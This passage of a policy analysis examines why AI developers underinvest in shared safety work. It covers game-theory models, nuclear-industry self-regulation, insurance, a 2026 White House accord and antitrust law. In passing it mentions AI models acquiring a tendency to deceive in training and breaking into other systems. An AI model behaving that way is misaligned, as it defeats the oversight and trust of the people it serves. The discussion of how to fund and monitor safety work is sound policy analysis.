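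The companies also had little to lose by helping each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for cloud computing customers, but hardly anyone chooses a cloud provider for its encryption software, so *k* was close to zero.

Shared software for testing AI models is in a similar position. Inspect Evals had to ask donors for $50,000 although large organisations use it, and its users might not notice poor maintenance until something goes wrong, or even then. Once somebody had found Heartbleed, everyone could install the fix and check that it worked, but a test that misses dangerous behaviour may keep producing reassuring results.

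### Do a few programmers do most of the work?

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024; abstract quoted in Willison 2024) estimates that 5 percent of open-source developers create 96 percent of the value to users. According to The Decoder, this group has nearly 3,000 people.

The study also estimates that writing the most widely used open-source software once, from scratch, would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses it had to write its own version, the total would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much. This ratio mostly reflects how many companies use the same code. It doesn't show how much they would pay for it, since many would buy a substitute or go without rather than write their own. *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (Whitacre, 2024) calls the study fundamentally flawed but helpful in parts, and notes that it was sponsored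 by the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects.

The 5 percent figure fits a volunteer's dilemma, but it counts the people who wrote the code, not those who paid for it. Many of these developers write open-source code as part of their jobs, so the volunteers in the model may be their employers.

Private returns could produce the same concentration. Lee, Moisa and Weiss argue in *Conditions for Open Source as a Signalling Device* (2004) that the best programmers contribute to Linux, a free operating system, partly because employers can read its public record of who wrote what and offer the best contributors higher pay. In their model, this credit becomes more valuable as a project grows and more people hear of it. Beyond some size, the credit loses value because more programmers with the same credentials compete for a limited number of well-paid jobs.

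Part of *r* can therefore go to a company's employees. An AI developer that lets its researchers publish under their own names may find it easier to hire them, and one that forbids publication may have to pay them more.

But credit doesn't attract people to every kind of work. Agrawal, summarising research by Lerner and Tirole, explains that programmers who want to show their skill prefer large, visible projects that are likely to succeed. OpenSSL needed people to recheck somebody else's old code, which earns little credit. Among AI developers, the same incentive should favour building new interpretability tools over maintaining old tests.

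### Security that depends on many companies

OpenSSL has many users but needs only one good set of maintainers. Other kinds of security depend on what every company does, and in those cases a larger industry can be less secure. Varian proves this for parties with different costs.

Suppose effort *x* leaves a chance of *e*^(−*x*) that attackers succeed. A company will keep adding effort until that chance falls to its cost per unit of effort divided by the value it places on security. Suppose this ratio is 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for four companies. The attackers' chance of success equals the lowest ratio, or 5 percent, if the companies' efforts add up, and the highest ratio, or 40 percent, if only the smallest effort counts.

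Suppose a fifth company joins, with a ratio of 0.5. The chance of a successful attack stays at 5 percent if the companies' efforts add up, but rises to 50 percent if only the smallest effort counts. An extra AI developer does no harm in this model when the companies share a defensive tool, but it may give thieves an easier target when the companies are securing model weights.

It also matters whether companies can see what others have done before they choose. When safety depends on the sum of two companies' efforts, the one that moves first can do nothing and leave the work to the other. If the first company has more at stake, it may leave the work to one that cares less and will do less. Varian therefore advises letting the company with the lower ratio of benefit to cost go first, because it will do nothing and the other will then do the whole job to its own higher standard.

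Moving in turn works better for weakest-link goods. If both companies choose at once, each may put in little effort because it expects little from the other. A company that goes first can safely choose the highest level of effort that both would accept, because it knows the other will match it. One AI developer's public commitment to strict security could therefore encourage its rivals to do the same, as long as they would also benefit and can verify that the developer has kept its word.

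Varian also adds an attacker who can respond. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If the defender's ratio is higher, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to work as hard as it can. Sharing a repair for a jailbreak lowers every developer's cost of defence. If the cost falls far enough, attackers will stop trying that method, which will benefit developers much more than the money each one saves.

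Competitors can also exchange warnings, but many would rather receive them than send them. The US government runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes on technical signs of attacks, such as the addresses of malicious servers. In June 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving this information and only six were supplying any. The prisoner's dilemma over incident reports predicts this imbalance. The count may exaggerate the free riding, since a single supplier could be passing on reports from many companies.

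The six AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum's private exchange are in a better position because they know one another and each can see who has sent nothing. Losing one member's reports also matters more in a group that small, so a threat to stop sharing is more serious.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The companies that ran US nuclear plants responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, an early account, describes an organisation with an $11 million annual budget that would write safety criteria, train operators and inspect each member's plants every year.

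The operators had a strong reason to care about each other's safety. One company's accident had halted nuclear development, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* presents the self-regulation that followed as a surprising success.

A shared reputation doesn't remove the temptation to free ride, though. Suppose ten operators each have a 1 percent chance of an accident in a given year, and strict inspections would halve it. An accident anywhere lowers every operator's payoff by 300, and inspections cost each operator 2. (The example ignores the extra damage to the operator that has the accident.)

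If all ten operators accept inspections, the chance of an accident somewhere in the industry falls from 9.6 to 4.9 percent. Each operator gains 14 from the lower risk and pays 2 for its inspections. But one operator's inspections lower the industry's risk by only about half a percentage point, which is worth about 1.4 to that operator, less than the 2 it pays. Each would therefore rather refuse inspections while the other nine accept them. With these numbers, the operators are in a prisoner's dilemma even though an accident at one plant hurts them all.

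Peer pressure was one solution. According to Claims Journal, INPO relied on harsh but private reviews and on the active participation of top executives from every US nuclear station. Michael Morris, who chaired the power company American Electric Power, called the involvement of chief executives the key to INPO's success. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, said in a presentation that its staff included technical people who had done the work themselves, and that its board was critical of its peers. An executive whose plant did badly had to face people who understood the problem and could be harmed by it.

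Insurance gave plant operators a financial reason to accept INPO's inspections. Reason described a plan to make operators eligible for insurance arrangements only if they complied with INPO's inspections and recommendations. Devanney argues in *Why is INPO far more effective than...*, a commentary hostile to the federal regulator, that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney also points to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes operators share any accident costs above the responsible company's own cover. In the example, an operator loses about 0.6 by accepting inspections, so it would accept them if refusing raised its premium even slightly.

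It is harder to say how much safer the plants became. US reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after the accident, and above 90 percent of the time in the three years up to 2010. A plant that rarely has to shut down is probably well run, but running time measures output, not the risk of a meltdown. The federal regulator also tightened its requirements after the accident, and operators gained decades of experience. The economists Wolak and Taylor credit INPO's monitoring and incentives as one of several reasons the industry managed risk relatively well. There was no comparable group of American plants without INPO.

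Ellis lists several conditions that other industries may lack. A single accident had transformed the utilities' industry. The utilities served different regions and competed little, their technology was essentially identical, and they had no secrets to protect from each other. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so an inspector on loan from a rival would be much less welcome. An independent body could do the inspections with a lower *k*, but its inspectors might know less about how the systems work.

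AI developers have the advantage of being few, so their chief executives could meet and no company could go unnoticed. But no AI failure has yet stopped the industry as Three Mile Island did, and a developer may expect customers to blame only the company at fault. The speed of AI development is another obstacle, because a developer may release several models in a year, whereas a reactor runs for decades and changes little between annual inspections. INPO also worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant, which gave members a reason to listen to private criticism before the regulator became involved.

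### How much of the benefit from research goes to others?

Nuclear operators could share safety lessons without losing customers. Most companies that do research can't separate sharing knowledge from losing customers so easily. When one company does more research, companies that use similar technology can learn from it, while companies that sell similar products may lose business. Economists have tried to measure both effects.

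Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, distinguished these effects in data on US companies. They compared companies' patent fields to judge whether they used similar technology, and the industries they sold in to judge whether they were rivals. They found the return to society from research was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it.

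Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the work to 1,985 companies and through 2015. They estimated a return of 58 percent to society and 14 percent to the company. Companies do research because of their own return, just as a lone provider does the work when *b* exceeds *c*. The gap of 44 percentage points suggests that they stop investing in research much too early, like a lone provider who ignores what others would gain from a better tool.

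The study's rough estimates are that a company's market value relative to its physical assets rose by about 3 percent when companies with similar technology did 10 percent more research, and fell by about 0.8 percent when its product rivals did 10 percent more.

These links may not be causal, since good prospects in a field may raise both research spending and share prices. Lucking and colleagues therefore looked at changes in research spending caused by changes in tax credits. The gain to companies with similar technology then shrank to about 1 percent, while the loss to rivals stayed at about 0.8 percent. In this test, the effects on market value nearly cancel out for a company whose technological neighbours are also its competitors. The effect of shared knowledge on productivity did not shrink, so the knowledge was still useful, but rivalry may have taken away much of the profit.

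Frontier AI developers are close in both technology and market, because they train similar models and sell them to the same customers. In the study's data, the two kinds of closeness were only moderately related, so many companies could learn from others that didn't compete with them. The average gap between social and private returns may therefore make sharing look less harmful to AI developers' business than it is.

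However, the loss to rivals measures how much a company's research hurts its competitors, while *k* is what the company loses when competitors use that research. The two are related, because a company gives up customers when it shares research that would have won them. This loss should be larger for a training method that improves the product than for a test of rare and dangerous behaviour.

Differences between industries support this view of *k*. Bloom and colleagues found stronger rivalry effects in pharmaceuticals than in computer hardware or medical devices. Lucking and colleagues suggest this is because drug companies can develop "me-too" drugs that compete closely with an existing one. AI developers also match each other's features quickly, so they have a reason to keep research secret if it improves what they sell.

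Fast technological change doesn't necessarily make rivalry worse. Between 1995 and 2004, during and after the internet boom, similar companies' research added an estimated 48 percent more to a company's market value than it had in the late 1980s, and the loss to rivals was 38 percent lower. Both effects then returned to roughly their earlier levels. But the benefit to productivity hardly changed, so high share prices may explain more of the difference than better sharing of research does.

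Publicly funded research has especially large spillovers. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) estimates the social return to non-defence US government research at 140 to 210 percent, according to ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025). Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) cites estimates that each £1 spent on research brings between £5 and £20 in social value. That wide range shows how uncertain such figures are, and they cover fields such as health and energy rather than AI safety.

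Governments also face a free-rider problem. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that the United States captures only half of the productivity benefits of its public non-defence research, partly because other countries can use openly published science. A country that pays for AI safety tools but has few frontier developers could capture an even smaller share. Britain, for example, pays for Inspect, but most of the companies whose models the tool can test are American or Chinese.

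## Should governments fund, assign or require shared safety work?

A government that pays for a safety tool, as Britain does for Inspect, may be funding something developers would never have built, or something they were about to build anyway. It could instead assign the work to one developer, offer a prize, or require the work by law. The best choice depends on why developers aren't already doing the work. Each may be waiting for another to do it, each may be afraid of being the only one to take part, or each may be better off not contributing, no matter what the others do.

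### When developers wait for each other

In a volunteer's dilemma with five developers, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, the developers expect a total of 40 if each leaves its choice to chance, and get 48 if exactly one builds the tool. A government can add the 8-point difference by naming the builder, without spending money or threatening anyone. The named developer gets 8 by building and 0 if nobody builds, so it will build as long as it believes that nobody else will.

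The other four get 10 each, so every developer will lobby for someone else to be named. A levy of 0.4 on each of the five removes the reason to lobby, because it covers the builder's whole cost and leaves all five with 9.6. The levy has to be compulsory, since a developer that skips it while the others pay gets 10. If the government doesn't know who can do the work most cheaply, it can invite bids.

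A prize for one developer can cost the government less than a grant for every developer that builds the tool. As the first section showed, a grant of 3 leads both of two developers to build, so the government pays 6. Now suppose only one developer can win the 3, and a coin toss decides the winner if both finish. If a developer expects its rival to build, it gets 9.5 on average by building too, which is less than the 10 it gets by free riding. If it expects its rival to wait, it gets 11 by building. The stable outcome is still one builder, and the government pays only 3. If the prize is larger than 4, however, both developers build.

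Several attempts can be worth paying for when research may fail. Suppose each attempt costs 2 and has an even chance of success, and a success is worth 10 to each of five developers. A second attempt adds 2.5 to the expected benefit of the developer that makes it, but a third adds only 1.25, so only two developers try. For the group, the third attempt is worth 6.25 and the fourth about 3.1, so four should try. A prize of 6, awarded by lottery among the developers that succeed, is just enough to attract a fourth developer but not a fifth, whose attempt would cost more than it adds for the group.

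A public institute can also build the tool itself. Every developer then gets 10, and the institute faces no competitive loss. But its costs may be higher, because it has to learn what a developer's own team already knows. Promising a delivery date can also discourage developers from building the tool sooner. In the waiting game, the tool costs 2 to build and each developer loses 1 for every month without it, so no developer will build during the last two months before the institute's promised date. If the institute then misses that date, the developers will have waited and still have no tool.

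### When nobody wants to be first

In a stag hunt, developers need reassurance that others will take part more than they need money. They can get it from an assurance contract, which is a pledge that binds its signatories only if enough others sign. In the example of the shared reporting format, a developer that takes part alone loses 2. With an assurance contract it loses nothing, because the pledge lapses if the other developer doesn't sign. Signing can't leave it worse off, so it doesn't have to guess how likely the other is to join.

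In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested an addition called a dominant assurance contract. A sponsor promises that if too few developers sign and the contract fails, everyone who did sign will get a small payment, say 0.5. Each developer now does better by signing, whatever it expects the others to do. If they all sign, the sponsor pays nothing.

If the contract requires all fifteen companies in an industry to sign, any one of them can block the scheme or demand a concession for joining. If a scheme with ten members is worth having, the contract should take effect once ten companies have signed.

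Assurance contracts are less reliable in the other games. In a volunteer's dilemma, a contract might have five developers pay 0.4 each and leave the tool unbuilt unless all of them sign. A developer can refuse to sign and ignore this threat, because it knows the others won't give up a benefit of 10 to save a cost of 2. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developers may all sign and then break the contract. Each would get 10 instead of 8 by cheating on a partner that kept its pledge, whereas in the stag hunt it would get 0.

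### When free riding always pays

A prisoner's dilemma requires a rule with a penalty. The tool from the second section is worth 10 and costs 2, but a lone provider also suffers a competitive loss of 9, so its payoff is 10 − 2 − 9 = −1. The table shows how a fine for not providing changes the payoffs in this game and in a volunteer's dilemma.

| Game | Remedy | Both provide | Free ride | Provide alone | Neither provides | Result |
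|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | None | 8 | 10 | −1 | 0 | Neither provides |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Fine of 1.5 | 8 | 8.5 | −1 | −1.5 | One provides |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Fine of 3 | 8 | 7 | −1 | −3 | Both provide |
| Volunteer's dilemma | None | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0 | One provides, or chance decides |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Fine of 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 | −3 | Both provide, and one copy is wasted |
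| Stag hunt | None | 8 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Both or neither |
| Stag hunt | Assurance contract | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both provide |

With a fine of 1.5, one developer does the safety work because it would be worse off if neither did, while the other still free rides. The payoffs then have the same order as in a snowdrift game. A fine of 3 makes providing the best choice whatever the rival does, so nobody has to pay it.

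In a volunteer's dilemma with five developers, the fine of 3 leads each developer to build its own copy of the tool, at a total cost of 10. Their combined payoff is 40, no better than if they had left the matter to chance. A better law would require every model to pass an adequate test but let one developer write the test for all of them. Such a law would also address adoption, where a prisoner's dilemma appears most often in the race models.

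A duty to publish can do more harm than a duty to build. When the competitive loss is 9, two developers that may keep their work secret each build the tool in private and get 8. If a law forces them to publish whatever they build, a lone builder gets −1, so neither builds and both get 0. Compulsory disclosure is safer for incident reports, because the developer already has the information and can't avoid the duty by doing less research. (It can avoid it by looking less hard for incidents, which is a reason to require monitoring as well.)

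### When does public money replace private money?

In *The Private Provision of a Public Good is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, Warr (1983) showed that moving money between people who all contribute to a shared good needn't change the total they contribute. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) extended the result to government spending in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*. If a government taxes the contributors and spends the money on the same good, each can cut its own contribution by the amount of its tax, leaving both total spending on the good and each contributor's remaining money unchanged.

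A donor has 50 and divides it equally between private spending and a shared good that nobody else pays for. If the government takes 10 from the donor and spends it on the good, the donor gives 15 instead of 25, and the total stays at 25. If the government takes the 10 from people who were giving nothing, the donor still gives 20, and the total rises to 30. The total also rises if the government takes more from a contributor than they were giving.

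For a company that maximises profit, the source of the money matters less, because the company doesn't spend more on a tool merely because it is richer. The lone provider in the fourth section spent 25 on a tool worth 10√*q* to it. If the government gives it 10 to spend on the tool, it will cut its own spending to 15, even if the money comes from taxpayers with no connection to the tool. The first 25 that the government spends therefore adds nothing to total spending on the tool.

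A matching grant avoids this because it lowers what the provider pays for each further improvement. Suppose the government covers 80 percent of the tool's cost. Another unit of quality then costs the provider only 0.2, so the provider keeps improving the tool until *q* reaches 625, the best level for all five developers together. The government pays 500 and the provider 125. With a fixed grant of 500, the provider would add nothing and quality would be only 500.

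An 80 percent subsidy rewards a company for relabelling its ordinary product work as safety research. Relabelling would be easy with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which make a model both safer and easier to sell.

Public money displaces little private work when no developer would have done the work without it. If a tool costs 12 and is worth 10 to each developer, a grant of slightly more than 2 is enough for one developer to build it alone. Displacement is also less likely when a developer publishes for a private return, such as credit, that it can't get from somebody else's tool.

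UK AISI's £27 million Alignment Project mostly avoids paying developers for what they already do, because its grants support research at universities and non-profits. The money could still displace donations from charities that fund the same researchers. Inspect displaced private work, since Apollo stopped developing its own testing software. That was still a gain if it freed Apollo's engineers to do work nobody else was doing.

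### Could an insurer pay for the research?

A developer that causes a very large disaster can't pay for all the damage. Suppose a company worth 100 has a 1 percent chance of causing harm of 10,000, and a safeguard that costs 2 would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth 50 to the public but only 0.5 to the company, which can't lose more than 100, so the company doesn't buy it.

Compulsory insurance could change that decision. If the law requires cover of 1,000, an insurer that prices the risk correctly will charge about 10 without the safeguard and 5 with it. The company will then spend 2 on the safeguard to save 5 on its premium. This happens only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard works.

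Insurance also weakens a developer's incentive to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. If an insurer covers 90 percent of the losses that a shared tool would prevent, the tool is worth 1 to each developer instead of 10, so no developer will pay 2 for it. The insurer saves the other 9. A single insurer that covers all five developers saves 45, so it has reason to pay for the research even if it costs 12, which no developer would have spent alone. If five insurers cover one developer each, none of them saves more than 9, and they face the same prisoner's dilemma the developers did.

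This fits the policy that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends. The law would require insurance for catastrophic risks but not routine ones. It would encourage a specialised insurer for the few large developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It would also rule out "pure captives", insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. A captive would have no reason to consider a tool's value to other developers.

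According to the same paper, some insurers have historically funded safety research and spread better practices, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or accepted box-checking exercises. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which didn't fund the research but belongs to an industry that would benefit from a mandate. AI disasters are hard to price because there is little experience of them, but a mutual might be worth having for its research budget even if its premiums were little better than guesses.

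### Which company should the rules cover?

Safety work can also benefit the businesses that build products on a developer's models. In Tsoy's model of an AI provider and its business customers, the provider decides how much to invest in safety before it negotiates fees. Suppose an improvement would cost the provider 6 and save its customers 10. If the negotiations split that saving evenly, fees rise by only 5, so the provider doesn't make the improvement, even though together they would gain 4.

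A subsidy of slightly more than 1 would change the provider's decision. A minimum safety standard would achieve the same improvement without public money, but would leave the provider 1 worse off. Tsoy finds that minimum standards raise safety investment whether they apply to the provider or to its customers. But strict standards lower profits and may slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy avoids that danger, but a government that doesn't know the size of the shortfall will probably pay too much or too little. Making the provider liable for accidents gives similar results to the basic model, in which it isn't liable.

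Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum safety standard can reduce safety. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and makes it somewhat safe. A specialist then adapts the system to a field such as medicine and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the system's final level of safety.

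In a simple example of the mechanism, each unit of safety brings in 4, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

- **No rule.** Each company adds 1 unit, for a final level of 2. Each earns 4 and spends 1, leaving 3.
- **A minimum of 1.8 for the specialist only.** The developer can now add nothing, because the specialist must reach 1.8 by itself to stay in business. The developer gets 3.6, the specialist gets 0.36, and the final level falls from 2 to 1.8.
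- **A minimum of 1.2 for the developer and 2.4 for the finished product.** Each company adds 1.2 units. The final level is 2.4, and each company gets 3.36, more than it had without a rule.

In the last result, the rule resembles an enforceable pledge. Each company gains from the safety the other adds, and because of the rule, each can be sure the other will do its part.

The backfiring effect doesn't appear in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributes the effect to simplifications in the earlier model, including its cost formula and its lack of direct competition between specialists. The effect also depends on the specialist being able to do the developer's share of the work. A company that adapts a model for travel agents can probably stop it from giving bad legal advice, but it can't easily remove a tendency to deceive that arose in training, so the developer couldn't leave that work to its customers.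 Rules for frontier risks should in any case apply to the developer, because most of the research is work that only the developer can do.

### What did the White House accord change?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Each promised four layers of control:

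1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they reveal.

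Almost all of this concerns each company's own models. The text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". None of the four layers requires a company to build a tool that others could use or to publish one it has built. The companies' shared commitment is to meet regularly and agree on safety standards and best practices.

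The accord could still indirectly increase the supply of shared work. Six companies that all need outside evaluators will want reliable tests, which raises each company's benefit *b* from an evaluation suite. An evaluator that works for several companies can also apply what it learns about testing at one to its work for the others, unless its contracts forbid it.

Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A public promise with no penalty can be enough in a stag hunt, where each company wants to take part if the others do, but it is a weak remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so a company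 that cuts corners may not even lose its rivals' trust.

In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race. If audits led labs to spend more on safety, the labs would also race faster, which would cancel part of the benefit. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would also raise the share devoted to capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4 percent.

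The signatories wrote that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. Gan points out that this would make the audits binding but leave each lab free to choose its speed. The model doesn't include how well audits detect problems, so we can't use it to judge whether they are worth having for detection alone.

### A standards body run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more permanent arrangement, an AI standards body. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the plan to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic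 and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI safety group tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan, they first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

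The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. A common test needs little enforcement once most developers use it, but incident reporting is a prisoner's dilemma and needs penalties. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and most American brokers have to belong to it, but the new authority's enforcement powers were still undefined in late September. It therefore seemed better prepared to agree on tests than to make companies report their own failures.

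It also isn't clear who would do the testing. 李's Chinese-language account of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, describes a debate over whether the authority should test models itself. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group think it lacks the resources to keep up. If each body expects the other to run a difficult test, they will face their own volunteer's dilemma. They could avoid it by dividing the tests between them before the authority opens.

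### Who writes the standard?

If large developers write a safety standard, it may favor them over small ones. Suppose compliance costs every developer 2. A developer with a profit of 100 can easily absorb this, but one with a profit of 1.5 will have to close. If the small developer would have taken 3 in profit from each large one, each large developer gains 1 overall from the standard. The large developers would therefore support it even if it made nobody safer, so their support is poor evidence that it works.

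Smaller developers have already complained about being left out. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in August 2026 between the government and leading AI companies about rules for frontier models. The government hadn't published the rules, which annoyed smaller labs. 李 reports a similar worry that the standards authority could become a barrier to entry and exclude developers of open models from writing the standards. Those developers and Meta were unlikely to face the authority's first round of assessments, but they might later if their models became capable enough.

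This kind of capability threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it doesn't give them a say in rules that may later apply to them. Public drafts and board seats for people who don't work for a developer would help. The candidates for scientific adviser reportedly include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, though the companies hadn't yet contacted everyone on their list.

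### What if the chosen provider is wrong?

Naming one provider saves money but makes the whole industry depend on that provider's judgement. Suppose a tool misses 20 percent of dangerous flaws. If a second tool had the same miss rate but failed independently, only 4 percent of flaws would get past both. If the second tool relies on the same AI model and assumptions as the first, it may miss nearly all the same flaws, and the share that gets past both would stay close to 20 percent.

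A government that pays for a second tool should therefore choose a team that works differently from the first, even if its tool is slightly worse. A public institute is a natural second provider because it has no product to defend. It can also plant flaws and test whether the first provider's tool finds them. Paying two developers to do the same job in the same way would give the industry more confidence in the tools without making them much more reliable.

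### Should taxpayers help foreign rivals?

A government that publishes a tool also gives it to developers in rival countries. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), by researchers from the Oxford Martin School, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, examines this international spillover. A global public good is one whose benefits cross borders.

The spillover can benefit the country that pays. Suppose foreign developers save 2 by using the tool for free and put all of it into competing harder, which costs the country 2. If a disaster caused by a foreign model would cost the country 1,000, and the tool makes that disaster half a percentage point less likely, the country gains 5 from the lower risk, which is more than the 2 it loses to competition. It should therefore publish the tool even if it counts only the benefits to its own citizens.

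The calculation can easily favour withholding the work instead. A training method that makes models both safer and more capable may save foreign rivals 20 instead of 2, and publishing a test for knowledge of biological weapons may reveal that knowledge. A government could share such work only with its own developers and allies and publish the rest. But developers and ministries both have reasons to exaggerate how sensitive their work is, so someone outside them should review what they withhold.

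## Does competition law stop developers from sharing safety work?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, is mostly about agreements between competitors. A developer can build a safety tool and publish it for everyone without such an agreement, so it faces little legal risk. The risk arises when developers make agreements to avoid waiting for each other or duplicating work, such as agreements to split the cost of a tool, draw lots to decide who builds it, or exchange findings in private.

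Suppose a tool costs 2 and is worth 10 to each of two developers. If they leave their choices to chance, each expects 8. If they agree to build one tool and split the cost, each gets 9. The agreement is worth only 1 to each, so they will drop it if they expect legal trouble to cost them more than that. For a tool that costs 12, the agreement is worth 4 to each, because neither would build the tool alone. Developers will accept more legal risk for the expensive tool, but if the risk still deters them, neither will have the tool.

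### What does US law forbid?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those that fix prices or divide a market between competitors, and judge most others case by case. In those cases, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach known as the rule of reason.

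Two developers that write a safety test together still compete on price and quality, so a court would probably judge their agreement on its particular facts and might well approve it. An agreement to pause development is riskier because it limits what the developers produce, which is one of the things the Sherman Act was written to stop.

It can be hard to tell a company's own decision from an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks a promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and that could turn the promise into an illegal agreement.

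Congress reduced the legal risk of joint research through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the Act, courts weigh qualifying projects case by case. Companies that notify the government of a project and later lose a lawsuit over it pay the plaintiffs' actual losses instead of three times that amount. Suppose each of the two developers sees a 2 percent chance of losing a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs' losses are 20. The expected cost is 1.2 with triple damages and 0.4 with actual damages, so notification would make it worthwhile to share the cheaper tool.

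This route suits a planned project with a contract. It excludes agreements that limit output, so it can't protect a pause. It also works poorly for urgent warnings. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving security research. Companies can instead ask for an opinion on a proposal from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, but an answer often takes months.

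The two agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors described "safety zones" for projects that were unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, arguing that the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who later became its chair, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked for comments on a replacement, but by early August 2026 they had issued no guidance on AI security. The withdrawal didn't make any collaboration illegal, but it left company lawyers with less to rely on when researchers ask whether they can safely talk to colleagues at a rival company.

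### What have developers avoided discussing?

The clearest example concerns distillation, or training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities cheaply. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

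Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models through distillation. But the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, later testified that concerns about antitrust law had made members cautious about discussing how to identify distillation and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

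This is better evidence of legal fear than silence about most other safety work would be, because distillation costs all these companies money, which gives them a commercial reason to fight it together. Developers could withhold incident reports even if the law were clear, because they fear embarrassment or losing ground to competitors.

Fear of competition law only partly explains why developers limit their cooperation on safety. Just Security calls it a central factor but accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, using ones that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of drawing more attention from regulators, but companies have ordinary reasons to hide their next product from a rival.

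Small developers probably face a larger barrier than large ones. A legal review takes up a larger share of a start-up's resources, and no start-up belongs to the Forum.

### What would the 2026 bill allow?

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. Members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six risks:

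1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
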